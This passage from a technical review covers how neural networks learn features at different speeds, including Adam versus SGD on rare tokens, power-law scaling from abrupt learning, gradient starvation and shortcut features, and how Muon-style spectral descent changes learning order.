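Word frequencies in text roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the most common word makes up about 9% of the text. Words outside the top 1,000 make up about a third, although each appears less than once in 11,000 words. If a network learns rare words slowly, its average loss can therefore fall slowly too, which wouldn't happen if rare words made up only 1% of the text.

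In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. They sorted the tokens it had to predict into ten groups by frequency, each covering about 10% of the data. Adam reduced the loss on every group. SGD made good progress on common tokens, but after 15,000 steps its loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training.

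Rare words might be harder to learn for reasons other than their rarity, so the researchers also varied frequency in images of handwritten digits. They kept the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added 10,240 new classes with five images each. The new images were copies of digits with a small barcode in one corner, and the class depended on both the digit and the barcode. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half of the data, while Adam made progress on both halves. The barcodes weren't the obstacle, because both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps when trained on the barcoded images alone.

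Removing the ordinary digits doubled the frequency of each barcoded class, from 1 in 20,240 to 1 in 10,240, which by the 1/p law should only halve its learning time. The actual difference was much larger, probably because of the learning rate. Each ordinary class made up about 5% of the mixed data, and in a simple model the most frequent class limits the learning rate for all classes, as the largest eigenvalue does in linear regression.

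Adam largely avoids this problem because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. Multiplying a gradient by the class frequency p changes its size but not its sign. For a model in which each class has its own input coordinate, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss on a class after training time t falls as 1/(pt) under gradient flow, but at a rate that doesn't depend on p under sign descent. The difference between Adam and gradient descent also appeared when every step used the full dataset, so random sampling of rare words doesn't cause it.

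Learning speed depends on how often an input pattern appears, not how often its label does. When inputs were nearly perpendicular to each other, gradient descent fitted rare classes as quickly as common ones, because each example had its own direction and all these directions were equally rare.

In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculated how many steps it takes to train a linear model that predicts each word from the one before. The eigenvalues in this model are the word frequencies. At a learning rate of one over the highest frequency, gradient descent learns the k-th most common word in roughly k steps. After t steps it has learned about t words, and under Zipf's law the remaining share of the loss is about 1 − ln t/ln d, where d is the vocabulary size. Gradient descent therefore needs about d^(1−ε) steps to reduce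 this share to ε, while sign descent needs a number proportional to √d. With d = 32,000 and ε = 0.1, these are about 11,000 and 180 steps, ignoring constants. The predictions matched the growth in training steps on real web text. Sign descent loses its advantage when frequencies fall faster than 1/k, because the few most common words then account for most of the loss.

### Disputes about Adam's advantage

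Unequal word frequencies only partly explain why Adam trains language models faster than SGD. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found that well-tuned SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Changing the batch size doesn't change the word frequencies, so frequency alone can't explain why the gap depends on batch size. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on human DNA, using a vocabulary of just five tokens that were nearly equally common, and Adam still reached a lower loss. But SGD could outperform Adam when a vision transformer learned image classes with a heavy-tailed distribution. Across all their tasks, larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam.

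For a fixed amount of data, smaller batches allow more steps, which may give SGD time to learn rare words. This would fit the 1/p law, but it wouldn't explain the DNA result.

These studies mainly compare average losses, so they don't contradict the finding that SGD learns rare words slowly. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) reproduced that finding with a small GPT-2 model, where SGD reduced the loss on common tokens but not on rare ones.

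Adam doesn't always remove the delay either. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks of the same kind, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. In a simplified model of two skills, the rare skill's learning time grew in inverse proportion to its frequency under SGD, but levelled off at twice the common skill's time under sign descent. Adam fell between the two.

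Under sign descent, the rare skill is delayed when it shares weights with the common one. Each weight's total gradient then takes the sign of the larger contribution, so the rare skill makes little progress until the common one is nearly complete. Liu and colleagues showed this using a loss with four terms, whose coefficients were 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four terms at the same pace when each had its own weight, but one after another when the weights were mixed so that every weight affected every term. Kunstner and colleagues' proof predicts no delay because it gives each class its own coordinate.

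### How many abrupt gains can make a smooth curve

The loss of large models tends to fall smoothly during training, roughly as a power of the number of steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this curve is the sum of many abrupt drops. In their model, knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. Each example depends on one quantum, and learning a quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the examples that depend on it. The k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

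If α = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. If the most common quantum takes 100 steps to learn, then by the 1/p law the k-th takes 100k² steps. After the network has learned the first n quanta, the share of the removable loss that remains is the sum of 1/k² over all k above n, divided by the sum over all k, which is 1.645.

| Quanta learned | Steps | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
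| 1 | 100 | 39% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.60% |

From the second row to the third, the number of steps increases 100-fold and the remaining loss falls about tenfold, so the loss falls roughly as steps^(−1/2). In general, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−α) and the number of steps to n^(α+1), so the loss falls as steps^(−α/(α+1)).

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different set of three bits out of 100. Extra input bits showed which task to solve. The tasks were equally complex, but their frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task plateaued and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common task to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly. This is good evidence that frequency alone can determine the order in which networks learn tasks.

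The exponent is less certain because the experiment used Adam, while the model assumes the 1/p law. If the network instead learned tasks one at a time, each taking the same time, n would be proportional to the number of steps and the loss would fall as steps^(−α). When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with several settings of Adam, the best-performing settings tended to give exponents between these two predictions, which are 0.29 and 0.4 for α = 0.4.

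In language models, the evidence for quanta is weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped predictions that seemed to depend on the same skill, and tentatively found that the group sizes followed a power law consistent with the hypothesis. But they also found that as models grew larger, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta, an explanation that makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) offer more direct support in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They grouped examples whose losses changed together during training, and found many abrupt gains that the smooth average had hidden.

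### Features of unequal strength

In the quantisation model, the pieces don't interact. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for a two-layer network whose hidden units could interfere. Their target is a sum of many features, each depending on its own direction and having an information exponent above 2. Every feature is present in every example, but the k-th has a strength proportional to k^(−β), with β above ½. The network learns each feature abruptly, at a time proportional to k^β, and the total loss follows a power law until the network runs out of hidden units.

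Their result also shows that a feature's share of the loss doesn't determine its learning time. The k-th feature when β = 1 and the k-th quantum when α = 1 both account for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k². Yet the hundredth feature takes about 100 times as long to learn as the first feature, while the hundredth quantum takes 10,000 times as long as the first quantum. This is because a feature's share of the loss is proportional to its frequency and to the square of its strength, while its learning speed is proportional to its frequency and its strength. A rare feature therefore takes longer to learn than a weak feature that is always present and contributes equally to the loss.

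Two later theories extend the argument to other networks. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) derives plateaus, sequential learning and power-law loss curves from a single mechanism when the importance of the target's directions follows a power law. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives power laws from step-like learning in the limit of very wide networks with very small starting weights.

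However, a smooth power law doesn't prove that a network learns each feature abruptly. In Tsiolis and colleagues' one-layer classifier, the loss follows a power law as soon as the initial plateau ends, without sharp drops. This happens only when class frequencies fall faster than 1/k, where k is a class's frequency rank. At exactly 1/k, as in Zipf's law for word frequencies, the loss falls by about the same amount each time the training time doubles, which is not a power law. So if language models follow a power law because of feature frequencies, the relevant features are probably not single words.

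### Frequency against complexity

The 1/p law predicts learning order only among features that are otherwise alike. Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, and a simple feature with an information exponent of 1 appears in a fraction p of examples, while a complex feature with an exponent of 4 appears in all of them. By the earlier estimates for online SGD, the complex feature takes a training time of about 100. The simple one would take about 1 if it were always present, so it takes about 1/p. If the two don't interfere, a network containing both learns the simple feature first when p = 0.1, because it takes about 10, but second when p = 0.001, because it takes about 1,000.

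The order can change again if each feature has its own network and its own best learning rate. The complex feature needs a much lower rate to limit noise, so it takes about a million examples, compared with 100,000 for the simple feature at p = 0.001. These figures omit constants, but they show that the training setup affects how rare a simple feature must be to be learned as slowly as a complex one.

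Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two features that each copied one input bit and two that each gave the parity of four bits. One feature of each type was present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. At both levels of complexity, the rarer feature accounted for less of the hidden activity at the end of training, even though the networks reported all four features perfectly. The researchers suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features receive more updates, but this experiment measured hidden activity, not learning time. The expected effect is also smaller than the fivefold difference in frequency, because a network can learn from a bit's absence as well as its presence. A bit present in 10% of examples has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a bit present in 50%.

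### Repeating and reweighting examples

The most direct way to speed up the learning of a rare feature is to show it more often. If a feature appears in 0.1% of examples, including each of those examples ten times raises its frequency to about 1%, and its learning time in the one-weight model falls from 4,600 to about 460. Multiplying the loss on those examples by ten has nearly the same effect under gradient flow. Under SGD, the copies add updates of ordinary size, while the weighting makes existing updates larger, which can make training unstable.

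Kunstner and colleagues tried weighting the loss on four tasks with unequal class frequencies. Dividing each example's loss by the square root of its class's frequency consistently improved on plain SGD, though it sometimes caused spikes in the loss. Dividing by the frequency itself, which makes all classes count equally, helped on two tasks but could do worse on the other two. Extreme weights change what the network optimises, so reducing the weighted loss may not reduce the original one.

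Neither method supplies new examples. When Michaud and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on a fixed dataset of parity tasks, the networks failed to learn a task if the dataset was below a rough minimum size, which was larger for rarer tasks. If a feature appears in 0.1% of examples, a network that needs 50 different examples of it needs a dataset of about 50,000. Copying the few examples of the feature in a smaller dataset may only help the network to memorise them.

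## Competition: how a learned feature slows the others

A network may fail to learn a feature, even one that is common, simple and closely tied to the label, because it has already learned another feature that predicts the same label. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It helps explain why networks rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers call the feature that defines the class the core feature.

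### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) is its answer. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x). It is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. The cross-entropy loss on the example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to any weight is proportional to

σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m),

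which is the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. At m = 0 this is 0.5, and at m = 5 it is 0.0067, so the example now contributes about 75 times less to the gradient. It makes no difference which feature produced the margin. Once one feature has made the network confident, the gradient shrinks for every other feature in the same example.

Now suppose each input has two features that both predict the label perfectly, x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the margin is 2w₁ + w₂. In a two-layer network, each effective weight is a product, w = uv. If u and v start equal, gradient flow gives

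dw₁/dt = 4w₁σ(−m), dw₂/dt = 2w₂σ(−m).

The logarithm of w₁ always grows twice as fast as that of w₂, so if both weights start at 0.001, then w₁/0.001 = (w₂/0.001)². When the first feature contributes 5 to the margin, w₁ is 2.5, or 2,500 times its starting value. By then w₂ has grown only 50-fold, to 0.05, and the second feature contributes 0.05 to the margin. The first feature therefore contributes 100 times as much as the second, although its scale is only twice as large.

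The network reaches this point at about t = 14. The second feature's contribution doesn't double to 0.1 until about t = 7 million, when the first feature's contribution reaches 20. Without the first feature, the second would have contributed 5 by about t = 28.

In a one-layer model that starts at zero, w₁ is always twice w₂, so the contributions stay at 4 to 1. When the total margin is 5, the second feature contributes 1. If an input then contained only the second feature, this model would give the right answer a probability of 73%, compared with 51% for the two-layer network. The two-layer network's final ratio also depends on its starting weights. If its effective weights started at 0.1, the ratio would be 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1.

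The example also works with other losses. Learning stops completely at a margin of 1 under squared error with targets of ±1, and also under the hinge loss, which is zero for any margin above 1. With either loss, the second feature's contribution would stay at 0.022 permanently.

### From the example to real networks

Tachet des Combes and colleagues studied starvation when one feature is rarer than the other. Suppose every example of a class contains one feature, a tenth of them also contain a second, and neither appears in the other class. They proved, under strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, that the rare feature contributes at most a tenth as much to the margin as the common one. When the network is 99.99% sure of the class from the common feature alone, it is at most 72% sure from the rare one alone. Rarity alone would only delay the second feature, according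 to the 1/p law, but here the common feature also removes most of the gradient before the network has learned the rare one.

They also brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all the altered test images correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. The network used brightness, though the test doesn't show whether its hidden layers had learned anything else about cats and dogs.

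Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined the effect for lazy networks trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are slightly mixed across the examples. Because the definition concerns the end of training, it describes a lasting reduction in the response, not just a delay in learning.

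In their simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units separated two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, and the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, Adam and several standard regularisers did not restore the curve.

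### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how complete this neglect can be. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In their synthetic data, every coordinate predicted the label perfectly, but one needed only a single piece, while each of the others needed several because the two classes alternated along it.

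They then scrambled coordinates across the test examples and scored the outputs on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the classes and 0.5 means guessing. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, but scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

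In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Scrambling the digits shuffled their outputs at random between the classes, while scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

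When two features both predict the label perfectly, a network can ignore one without losing accuracy on ordinary test data. In another experiment, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex one still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy, although they could have reached 100% by using a complex one. This was the best result from a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings.

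Their proof is narrower than their experiments. It shows that a network with one hidden layer, trained with the hinge loss for a fixed number of steps, ends up with far larger weights on the simple coordinate than on the complex one.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish two properties of a feature that affect how much a network relies on it. Predictivity is how often the feature, used alone, gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They raised a feature's availability by increasing its scale, and lowered it by passing the feature through layers of a random nonlinear network.

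A good classifier should make some use of any informative feature, so the experiments measured a network's reliance on the shortcut relative to that of the statistically optimal classifier. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but larger in scale, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied mainly on the shortcut even if it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias increased with network depth, but linear networks showed little of it.

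This last result seems to conflict with the two-feature example, in which a linear network relied almost entirely on the larger feature. Differences in the data probably explain this. Hermann and colleagues' features were noisy, so no linear classifier could fit every example, and the loss had a single lowest point. Rescaling a feature changes how soon a linear network reaches that point but not how much the feature contributes there. A nonlinear network can also curve its decision boundary around the exceptions, removing the errors that would otherwise push it to learn the core feature.

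Hermann and colleagues also derived the difference between linear and ReLU networks from the neural tangent kernel. Their calculation approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes little variation within each class, and the bias first appears in a ninth-order derivative. The calculation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The same pattern appeared in images. A residual network relied too much on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one was more predictive. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, networks used the background far more than was justified by how well it predicted the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background for their type.

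*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in practical tasks such as classifying textiles and tissue samples. Networks relied mostly on the lowest spatial frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on images with artificial fog. The networks did better with less information, so they had not been making good use of the finer patterns. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the gain was only 0.6%.

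Predictivity and availability are hard to separate completely, because predictivity also affects learning speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for lazy networks. If a shortcut matches the label in a fraction α of examples, the network learns it faster at first when its strength times 2α − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. A shortcut that matches the label in 95% of examples must be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, while one that matches in 75% must be more than twice as strong. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise measured higher availability for shortcuts that correlated more closely with the true label.

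### Unlearned or merely unused

A network's hidden layers can compute a feature that its answers don't depend on. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by retraining only the last layer of a trained network on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

In one experiment, a small network sorted handwritten digits into five classes, and most training images of each class shared a colour. The table gives accuracy on the combination of class and colour that the network handled worst.

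| Training images in their class's usual colour | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy when colour was not linked to class. So at correlations between colour and class of up to 95%, the hidden layers contained nearly everything needed to recognise the digits.

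The bottom row is harder to interpret, because hidden layers can be useful for recognising features they never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues controlled for this using images that joined two pictures, like those of Shah and colleagues. They trained one network on the simple half alone, then retrained its last layer to recognise the complex half. Its accuracy was 92.5% when the complex half was another digit but only 61.4% when it was a car or truck.

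When the simple half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, networks trained on the joined images did better than this control. When it matched in every image, the result depended on the complex half. If the complex half was a second digit, retraining gave about 99% accuracy, well above the control. If it was a photograph of a car or truck, retraining gave about the same accuracy as the control, so training on the joined images had taught the network little or nothing about the photographs. Shah and colleagues had trained their networks under this last condition, with a perfect shortcut and a much harder core feature.

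Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation of why retraining the last layer works. In their networks, some hidden units came to respond to the shortcut and others to the core feature, so a new last layer could reduce the weights on the shortcut units. The network kept those units even after it had learned the core feature. But when Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested retraining on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts, although retraining could improve accuracy on the worst group.

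### When "later" becomes "never"

A simple calculation shows how strongly a shortcut slows a core feature that always gives the right label. Suppose the shortcut is right in a fraction ρ of examples, and the network has learned only the shortcut. Its loss is lowest when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of ρ. The probability of the wrong answer is then 1 − ρ where the shortcut is right and ρ where it is wrong, which averages 2ρ(1 − ρ). In an untrained network the average is ½, so the gradient that drives the core feature has shrunk by a factor of

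1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)).

The delay factor is 2.8 for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, 25 at 99% and 250 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the shortcut's accuracy approaches 100%. An imperfect shortcut therefore delays the core feature by a finite factor if training uses fresh examples. A perfect shortcut lets the gradient shrink towards zero, as in the two-feature example, so the core feature can take millions of times longer to learn.

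Qiu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained two-layer networks on fresh examples in which both features were parities, with the shortcut depending on fewer bits than the core feature. The shortcut had little effect on the core feature's learning time until the correlation between the two features passed a threshold, after which the time rose sharply. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed learning. When the two features agreed in 99% of examples, the networks still eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The researchers suggest that strong shortcuts also cause delay because hidden units that have learned them are hard to redirect.

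With a fixed training set, the delay can become permanent. If a shortcut is right 99% of the time, a set of 1,000 examples contains only ten exceptions. A large network can memorise those ten, and the remaining gradient then disappears before the network has learned the core feature. With a million examples there are 10,000 exceptions, and learning the core feature may be easier than memorising them all.

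The compression account of Marty and colleagues makes this dependence on data precise. They treat a trained network as the shortest description of the labels in its training set, given the inputs. For N examples, the length to minimise is

(bits to describe the model) + N × (average excess bits per label).

The excess is the number of bits that the model's errors and uncertainty add beyond what the best possible predictor would need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour model takes 500 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.5 bits per label, while a shape model takes 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.1. The colour model gives the shorter total below N = 4,500/0.4 = 11,250, and the shape model gives the shorter total above it. If colour predicted every label perfectly, the colour model would have no excess and would give the shorter total for any amount of data.

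Marty and colleagues confirmed that networks abandoned a colour cue at smaller training set sizes when the cue was noisier. But the switch was gradual. The account predicts a sudden switch because it covers only models that use one kind of feature at a time.

More data can also make a network less reliable. In a second experiment, each image carried a small watermark that revealed its source, which helped to predict the label. To use the watermarks, networks had to memorise many patterns. They relied most on the digit's shape at intermediate training set sizes and turned to the watermarks when they had more data. Adding more patterns delayed the switch to the watermarks. With more data, networks therefore rely more on whatever is most predictive in the training set, which helps only if that is the core feature.

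### Remedies during training

Some methods train a first network briefly, then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. They rely on the early network having learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues built a counterexample from features made of easy and hard parts. Their networks learned parts of the shortcut and the core feature at the same time, so the early mistakes didn't isolate the examples where the shortcut failed.

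Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This limits how confident the network becomes, so well-classified examples keep contributing to the gradient. On photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with gender, a version with four settings to tune raised accuracy on the worst group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

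They also tested the penalty on coloured digits whose link between colour and label reversed at test time. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The network still learned colour but gave shape more influence. Starvation was not the only reason for a network to rely on colour, because colour predicted the training label 80% to 90% of the time, while label noise limited shape to 75%. The settings for the penalty and for the methods it was compared with were also chosen using the test conditions.

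An output penalty can't help the network learn a feature when another feature predicts every label equally well. In the two-feature example, the penalty would reduce the factor σ(−m) that both weights share, so training would stop sooner, but w₁ would still grow as the square of w₂.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got networks to use the photographs in Shah and colleagues' joined images. Yunis trained a small network and recorded the three strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, then trained a new network on the same data while preventing it from using those directions. Yunis repeated this procedure over many rounds.

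In the first rounds, swapping the digit for the other class's digit reversed nearly every answer, while swapping the photograph changed almost none. In later rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of images, while swapping the digit caused fewer errors than guessing would. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell, because the digit is the easier clue. The method also failed to scale to larger image networks, where combining the hidden layers of networks trained this way gave 30.4% accuracy on a new task, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts.

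The noise in SGD may also weaken shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts while small random batches favour core features. It assumes that separate parts of the network specialise in each feature, which matches what Qiu and colleagues saw. But Shah and colleagues trained with SGD and still found networks that ignored the other features entirely, so noise is evidently not enough when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly. Another proposed remedy is sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

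### When an early feature helps a later one

A learned feature reduces the gradient for another only if the two overlap in what they predict. Let the label be the sign of z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each z is independently +1 or −1. The coordinate z₁ alone gives the right label 75% of the time. Yet a network that has learned only z₁ has the same average gradient along z₁z₂ as an untrained network, because z₁ and z₁z₂ are uncorrelated. The trained network's larger weight on z₁ also makes z₂ easier to find, through the stepping-stone effect described earlier.

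*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a study of a newer optimiser, describes simplicity bias as an implicit curriculum that is often necessary for learning. Learning early features can also produce hidden units that are useful for other tasks. In a control experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish 0 from 1. After they retrained its last layer, it could tell coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy. Random hidden units might have given some of that accuracy, so the figure is an upper limit on what learning the digits contributed.

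Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that starving the weaker features protects a network from fitting accidental patterns when the strongest features in the training data also work on new data. The small gradient that keeps a network from learning the photograph beneath a digit would then also keep it from learning noise.

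## The optimiser and the architecture: what happens beyond plain gradient descent

Most of the speed laws so far assume gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The network, its starting weights and the data determine the gradient, and the optimiser turns the gradient into a change in the weights. Other optimisers calculate this change differently, which can affect how fast a network learns each feature, as Adam does for rare words. Experiments that change only the optimiser can show how much of the difference in speed between features comes from gradient descent.

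### Steps that ignore the size of the gradient

The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient G. The singular value decomposition G = Σ gₖpₖrₖᵀ splits the gradient into modes, each with a direction pₖrₖᵀ and a size gₖ. Gradient descent subtracts ηG from the weights, so it moves the weights by ηgₖ along each mode. Spectral descent replaces every nonzero gₖ with 1, so it moves them by η along each of these modes.

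Spectral descent is an idealised form of Muon, a 2024 optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon also averages recent gradients, and it makes the sizes only approximately equal because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow.

Suppose a gradient has two modes, with sizes 4 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Gradient descent moves the first mode by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, while spectral descent moves both by 0.1. Near a saddle point, both sizes might be 1,000 times smaller. Gradient descent then moves the modes by 0.0004 and 0.0001, but spectral descent still moves both by 0.1. With spectral descent, strong modes therefore no longer move faster than weak ones, and training doesn't slow down near saddle points.

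### Muon in linear networks

*To Use or not to Use Muon* works out the consequences for a two-layer linear network. Under gradient flow, a mode's weights a and b in the two layers grow slowly at first, because the growth of each is proportional to the other. Under spectral descent with very small steps, both grow at a rate of 1 until their product u reaches the correlation strength s. If they start near zero, then

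u = t² until t = √s.

A mode with s = 4 and a mode with s = 1 follow the same curve until t = 1, when the network has learned all of the weak mode but only 25% of the strong one. It finishes learning the strong mode at t = 2. Learning time grows as √s instead of shrinking as 1/s, so the network finishes its weakest modes first. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same reversal when they used Muon to factor a matrix into two others, which is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network on whitened inputs.

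The size of the starting weights also hardly matters under spectral descent, because there is no plateau for smaller weights to prolong. Reducing u₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the weak mode's half-way time only from 0.68 to 0.71, whereas the same reduction doubles it under gradient flow.

Attention heads also grow together. When a linear attention model learns to do regression from long input sequences, it learns a direction of variance λ in time proportional to λ^(−1/3) under spectral descent, compared with 1/λ² under gradient flow for heads that start at the same size. A direction with an eighth of the variance takes 64 times as long under gradient flow but only twice as long under spectral descent. The proof assumes that the starting weights line up with these directions, but heads still grew together in simulations without this assumption.

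Spectral descent ignores the size of the gradient, so it still takes a full step when the network has learned a mode and the mode's gradient contains only small errors. As a result, the mode oscillates around its correct value at the end of training. Adding momentum did not stop this in the simulations.

### What the order is worth

To see whether learning features in parallel has a cost, the same study trained a small image network on handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with Muon. Each image also had one bright pixel whose position revealed the class. Both networks were then tested on digits without the pixel and on digits with another class's pixel. The SGD network used only the digit for much longer than the Muon network did. By the end of training, the SGD network relied more on the digit and the Muon network more on the pixel. A linear probe could recover both clues from both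 networks throughout training, so the networks differed in how much their outputs depended on each clue.

When the pixel was dim, the digit was the stronger feature and SGD reached higher accuracy on digits alone, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature. Learning features evenly therefore helps against a shortcut only when the shortcut would otherwise dominate.

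The researchers also tested whether networks learn structure shared across tasks. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven outputs each had their own decoder, with one hidden layer in between. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and output. A linear network trained with SGD gave the right answers for all 49. Spectral descent fitted the 14 perfectly but did poorly on the rest. Under gradient descent, weights used by many pairings receive a larger gradient and grow faster, and spectral descent removes that advantage.

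In a similar test, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had not practised, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon or Adam it could not. The model also failed with SGD when the researchers used the cross-entropy loss, normalised the activity in each layer, or added fully connected layers. Most language models use all three, so this test is weak evidence about them.

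### Small batches bring the order back

Muon's success in practice is puzzling if learning strong features first helps networks generalise. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, propose that the noise in small batches restores this order.

For a single mode, spectral descent uses only the sign of the gradient, and noise sometimes makes that sign wrong. Suppose the true gradients of two modes are 4 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 10. The sign is right 66% of the time for the first mode and 54% of the time for the second. Wrong steps cancel some of the right ones, so the average step is 0.31 of a full step for the first mode and 0.08 for the second. In general, the average step for a gradient g is erf(g/(σ√2)), where erf is the error function. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, this is about 0.8g/σ, which is proportional to the gradient,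 as in gradient descent.

| Noise σ | Average step, gradient 4 | Average step, gradient 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 3.9 |

Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so the bottom row corresponds to a batch 10,000 times smaller than the top row's.

For a two-layer linear network with strong noise, the average growth of a mode follows

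du/dt = √u (s − u).

The next table gives the time the network takes to learn half of each mode. Gradient flow starts from u₀ = 0.001 and the other two start from near zero. The units of time differ between rows, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Optimiser | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| Spectral descent, no noise | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise | 0.88 | 1.76 |

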